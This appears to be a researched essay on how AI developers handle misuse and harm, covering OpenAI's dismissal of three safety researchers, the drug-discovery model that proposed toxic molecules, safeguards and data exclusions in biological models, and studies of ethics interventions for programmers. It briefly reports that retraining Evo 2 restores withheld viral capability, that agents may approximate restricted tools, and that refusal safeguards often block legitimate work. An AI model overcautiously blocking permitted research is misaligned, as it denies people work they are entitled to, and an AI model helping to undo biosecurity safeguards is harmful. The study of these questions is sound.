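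OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. It suspected a leak of model designs. It also had reason to worry about security because the dismissals followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging a room where its executives met (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

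The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak says he was told, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

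Outsiders can't settle who is right. Disappearing messages might conceal a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect its secrets or its former employees' privacy, or because its case is weak. The researchers naturally describe their own conduct favorably. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may have frightened other employees. Employees who don't know which rule a colleague broke can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, and may decide it is safest to stop talking to outside experts altogether.

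That would harm the staff and weaken the company's case for building. A company that asks the public to trust it because it is careful needs people who can speak up when it isn't. Korbak and colleagues recommend that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and that it keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Clear rules would also protect the company's secrets. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and why it justified dismissal.

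The law gives limited help to employees who suspect that a model is dangerous. Departing OpenAI staff used to risk losing their shares if they did not sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which dropped the practice in 2024 only after journalists exposed it. Since January 2026, a California law has forbidden large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the danger has to be specific and substantial, and the law's list of recipients does not include independent researchers. An employee who needs an outside expert to assess the evidence still takes a risk by showing it to one.

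## What happens when developers are asked to imagine misuse

The largest AI companies employ people to imagine how a customer might build a weapon, but most scientific software comes from small teams with nobody in that role. One such team worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, with just over a dozen staff. The company uses machine learning to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2021 the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference series, invited it to give a talk on how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that Switzerland started the series in 2014 to assess how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

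Urbina, Ekins and colleagues wrote in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck" them. They had been "vaguely aware of security concerns" about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed these did not apply to people who work mainly on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not led them to question this assumption.

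To prepare for the talk, the developers tested whether their model could propose toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Fabio Urbina, who worked on the exercise, as saying that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

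The team sincerely had not thought of misuse, but it was not hard to foresee. Sean Ekins, who runs the company, told WRAL TechWire that misuse had been "the last thing on my mind", and that the organisers had probably invited him because of his research on predicting toxicity. Arms-control specialists apparently needed only a general idea of that research to see how someone might abuse it. The chemists knew far more about the models, but their aim was to avoid toxicity, so they never thought of it as something a user might want.

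Some readers thought the alarm was exaggerated. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already has enough such agents. A list of predicted poisons is far from being a weapon, and Ekins concedes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the work was very preliminary and that the team did not examine whether anyone could make the new molecules. The exercise is better evidence about the developers than about the danger, because it shows that experts can work on a dual-use technology for decades without asking how someone might misuse it.

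### What the company did next

Noticing a harm, feeling responsible for it and changing the product are different things, but researchers who study developers often confuse them. Ekins and his colleagues noticed the harm and came to feel responsible, since Ekins wrote that they had a duty to ensure that others did not misuse such tools. There is less evidence that they changed the product. Ekins says the company stopped the exercise early, withheld details and would never share the molecules, although people emailed to ask for them. It had not licensed the software to anyone "as yet" and used it for clients only under its own close control, but he does not say whether any of that control was new.

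The team said more about what others should do. It recommended discussing misuse at major conferences, including impact statements in funding applications and teaching computing students about misuse early, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). It also wanted a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and suggested that developers release code only on request and offer models through an online interface, which lets them control use.

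Publication led to meetings for Ekins with the White House and several US government departments, but it also showed a worldwide audience that such misuse was possible. The team had censored its own paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details. In later slides, Ekins asks whether the work should have been done at all and advises others to weigh the benefits and risks before they start. Imagining the misuse in a written scenario, without demonstrating it, would have carried less risk but would probably have attracted much less attention.

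### Safeguards in biological AI models

Few developers of biological AI have followed the advice about access. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, from protein design tools to general chatbots with knowledge of biology. Only 3.8 per cent are available solely through an online interface, while 58 per cent come with open code for running them. Developers documented some kind of safeguard for 3.2 per cent of the models and a pre-release risk assessment for 2.5 per cent.

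Ninety-five per cent of the leading chatbots have some safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models, or roughly 17. The chatbots account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Universities produce most biological models, and few universities have safety teams or published frameworks comparable to those of the chatbot companies.

The 97 per cent figure can't be read as the share of developers who were careless, because many of the models could do little harm and their developers had nothing to guard against. The true share of models with safeguards could also be somewhat higher than reported. Epoch used a language model to extract most of the information from papers, and its staff checked every safeguard extracted this way but may not have caught the ones it missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that looked only at the highest-performing tools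 and rated 23 per cent of them as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. A high proportion is to be expected, since the rating took accessibility into account, but it means that about one in seven of the best tools (0.23 × 0.615) had high potential for misuse and was fully open source.

Some developers explain why they added no safeguard. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) presents a model for studying gene activity in individual cells, and answers a conference checklist's question about safeguards with "N/A". One reason it gives is that the model does not design biological sequences, which is relevant to the risk. Another is that the release is "intended solely for research use", which again appeals to intention.

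A developer who does see a danger has fewer options than a chatbot company. A chatbot can refuse a request, but a model trained on DNA or proteins can't detect what its user intends or refuse anything, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. The developer therefore has to limit either who can use the model or what it learns.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its model Evo 2 on DNA from all domains of life but chose to leave out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, withheld viral proteins from the version they released openly. These exclusions measurably limited what the models could do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 became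 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and that Evo 2 performed poorly on viruses that infect humans.

That effect is partly reversible. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out, and it improved at the relevant tasks. Evo 2 is the largest fully open biological model, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*, so anyone with the skill and the data could retrain it this way. The omission also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to treat them. Developers who are cautious about data may still do risky research. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that Arc scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses, which raised hopes for medicine and fears about future pathogens.

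Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data before it reaches developers. They propose five levels for pathogen data, the lowest of which covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how a virus with pandemic potential might become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. Approved scientists would analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure system without taking copies away. The rules would apply to newly created data, because nobody can recall dangerous data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls, but which data matters most is uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important, but some models predict viral fitness from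 genetic sequences alone.

Data controls would also stop some people more than others. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes laypeople, states, and small committed groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Withholding data would probably hinder groups like the cult most, because a state may be able to reproduce the missing data and a layperson would struggle to make anything even with the full dataset.

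General AI agents could weaken controls on specialised tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents can already help people choose and operate biological tools, and may learn to approximate restricted ones. The Forum is an industry body, so its members are warning about their own products. How much the agents' refusals help depends on the model. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biology questions and the least cautious refused under 10 per cent. No open-weight model refused even half. Scientists interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) said that safeguards often block legitimate work.

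### Surprises and what developers imagine

An unexpected invitation made Ekins and Urbina think about misuse. In *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues found that surprises had a similar effect on other developers. They interviewed 64 people who created AI and five executives, mostly in 2018 and 2019, about how they dealt with the possible consequences of their ideas. None of the interviewees' organisations had an established procedure for this.

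How surprise affected developers seemed to depend on what surprised them. Often it was the technology itself, and this mostly made them optimistic. One had built a neural network to predict whether drugs would bind to a target, and found that it had also sorted the drugs into groups without his asking. He called this "super cool". Developers in this mood described AI as magic and its harms as remote. They tended to leave moral questions to regulators or ethicists, or to adopt a general rule such as refusing military work, and then developed their ideas without further constraint. "Bad people can do bad things with everything," one said, a simple version of the neutrality claim.

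Surprises from outside the technical work were rarer and more sobering. A developer of a health-care robot saw fear in elderly people's eyes during a test and began to put their comfort ahead of accuracy. Another talked to a Marxist sociologist about what AI tools might do to people's jobs. Because he did not want his game-making software to replace human artists, he later designed it to wait for them, sometimes for a week, which he described as "kind of engineering slowness into the system."

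This is one of the few cases in which a developer noticed a harm, felt responsible and changed the product. But the solution depended on him personally. A competitor could build the same software without the delay, and an employer with sales targets might have removed it.

About half of the interviewees leaned towards the optimistic way of thinking and about 30 per cent towards the darker one. Most showed some of both. Nine showed none of the darker kind, while only one showed none of the optimistic kind. Developers dismissed predictions of an AI apocalypse as unrealistic, so these had little influence on them. When a system failed at something simple, they tended to conclude that it was harmless. That is a poor inference about misuse, because a tool that fails half the time can still help a swindler who needs only a few successes.

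The interviews can't prove that the surprises caused the change in attitude. People who already worry about consequences may be more likely to seek out sociologists or remember a frightened patient. Developers who chose applied work also met users more often. Hagtvedt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these differences from the effect of the surprises, and that their study does not show which approach reduces harm. The optimists' preference for general rules isn't obviously worse. Once passed, a law covers every developer, including those who never meet a frightened patient.

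The drug-discovery case fits this explanation well. The 40,000 molecules were a technical surprise, much like the grouped drugs that delighted the other developer. If the explanation is right, the molecules alarmed Ekins and Urbina because someone had already asked them about weapons.

### Telling programmers that bias is their job

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, tested a more direct approach. They recruited 263 programmers in the United States for a five-minute online experiment and randomly assigned each to read one of two short texts. One text said leading experts agreed that programmers have a technical role, and that bias in AI is a problem for companies, governments and other specialists. The other said the experts agreed that programmers share the responsibility. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7.

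| Average rating | Text denying responsibility | Text asserting responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Feels responsible for fairness in AI | 4.80 | 5.57 |
| Believes programmers are able to correct bias | 4.66 | 5.18 |
| Intends to correct bias (everyone) | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Intends to correct bias (less egalitarian participants) | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Intends to correct bias (more egalitarian participants) | 5.61 | 5.70 |

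The texts had a large effect on the less egalitarian participants and almost none on the others, who intended to correct bias whatever they had read. Román Almánzar and colleagues divided the sample at a score of 2.5 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so the less egalitarian group must include many people who mildly favour equality. They therefore overstate when they describe this group as people who prefer hierarchy between social groups.

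In the experiment, the two texts had no statistically significant effect on how serious participants thought the problem of bias was, but they did affect whether participants considered it their job. This supports the suspicion that the engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews, who acknowledged harm but assigned responsibility for it to someone else, did not need more information about harm.

It is less clear what would have helped them. No group read a neutral text, so the experiment can't show whether one message raised people's intentions or the other lowered them. If the denial caused most of the difference, companies would gain more if they stopped telling engineers that ethics belongs to another department than if they gave them inspiring talks. Participants also answered within minutes of reading what experts supposedly believed, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers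 wanted. The statements concerned bias, which is usually an implementation harm, so the results don't show whether a programmer willing to fix a biased model would also turn away a customer.

Nobody observed whether any participant went on to correct anything. An intention costs nothing in a survey, whereas at work it competes with deadlines.

### Codes of ethics, lists of harms and ethics reviews

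Professional codes are the oldest of these counter-practices. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, members should avoid harm. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code influences decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios posing ethical problems, and told some of them to consider the code. This group's answers did not differ detectably from those of a control group.

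The result doesn't prove that the code has no effect. Suppose half of the 105 professionals saw the code, each question had a yes or no answer, and 50 per cent of the control group gave the more ethical one. The difference on a single question would then clearly stand out from chance only if about 70 per cent of those who saw the code gave that answer. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect. But even a modest benefit would be disappointing under such favourable conditions, when participants had the code in front of them and no bonuses at stake.

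The scenarios also presented developers with problems that somebody had already identified, so the experiment tested their judgement but not their ability to notice problems themselves. Ekins and his colleagues would probably have answered a scenario about nerve agents well in 2020, but nobody had given them one.

Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, is meant to help developers notice potential harms while they write the instructions that turn a general language model into a particular application. It shows news reports of incidents involving similar applications and uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, whom it might affect and what harm could follow. Developers can edit these suggestions and add their own. In a study with 42 people who build prototypes of such applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own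 after using Farsight, and found it more useful than existing resources. They also said it made them think more about users and about harms beyond the immediate ones.

The study is decent evidence that a prompt at the right moment helps developers notice harms, at least for a short time. It measured what people could list and what they thought of the tool, but didn't follow their applications to release. A longer list doesn't necessarily contain the harms that matter most, and a developer who has to read twenty improbable ones may learn to skip them. A developer could also take comfort in the list, believing that thinking about misuse is the same as dealing with it.

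Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who apply to participating grant programmes to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines questions the researchers and can ask for revisions. The researchers don't receive the money until they have completed the process. Unlike conference impact statements, the review takes place before the work begins.

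In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an evaluation of the review's first year with a large AI grant programme. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often, along with harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered the survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. Because so few researchers answered, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent.

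Of these three tests, Stanford's comes closest to measuring a change in the product, but it relies on what researchers said about their own work. It had no comparison group, and people who want future grants have a reason to be polite about the process. Those who said the review had influenced their design might have added a new safeguard or just an extra paragraph about the dataset. Still, 42 per cent said it had not influenced their design, which suggests that they weren't simply flattering the panel.

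A convincing trial would randomly assign projects to such a review or to the usual procedure, then have assessors who didn't know which group each project was in examine what the teams released. If 10 per cent of teams normally add a safeguard against misuse and the review doubled that to 20 per cent, the trial would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No single laboratory or start-up has that many projects, but a national research funder does, and it could introduce the review gradually and choose by lot which applicants go through it first.
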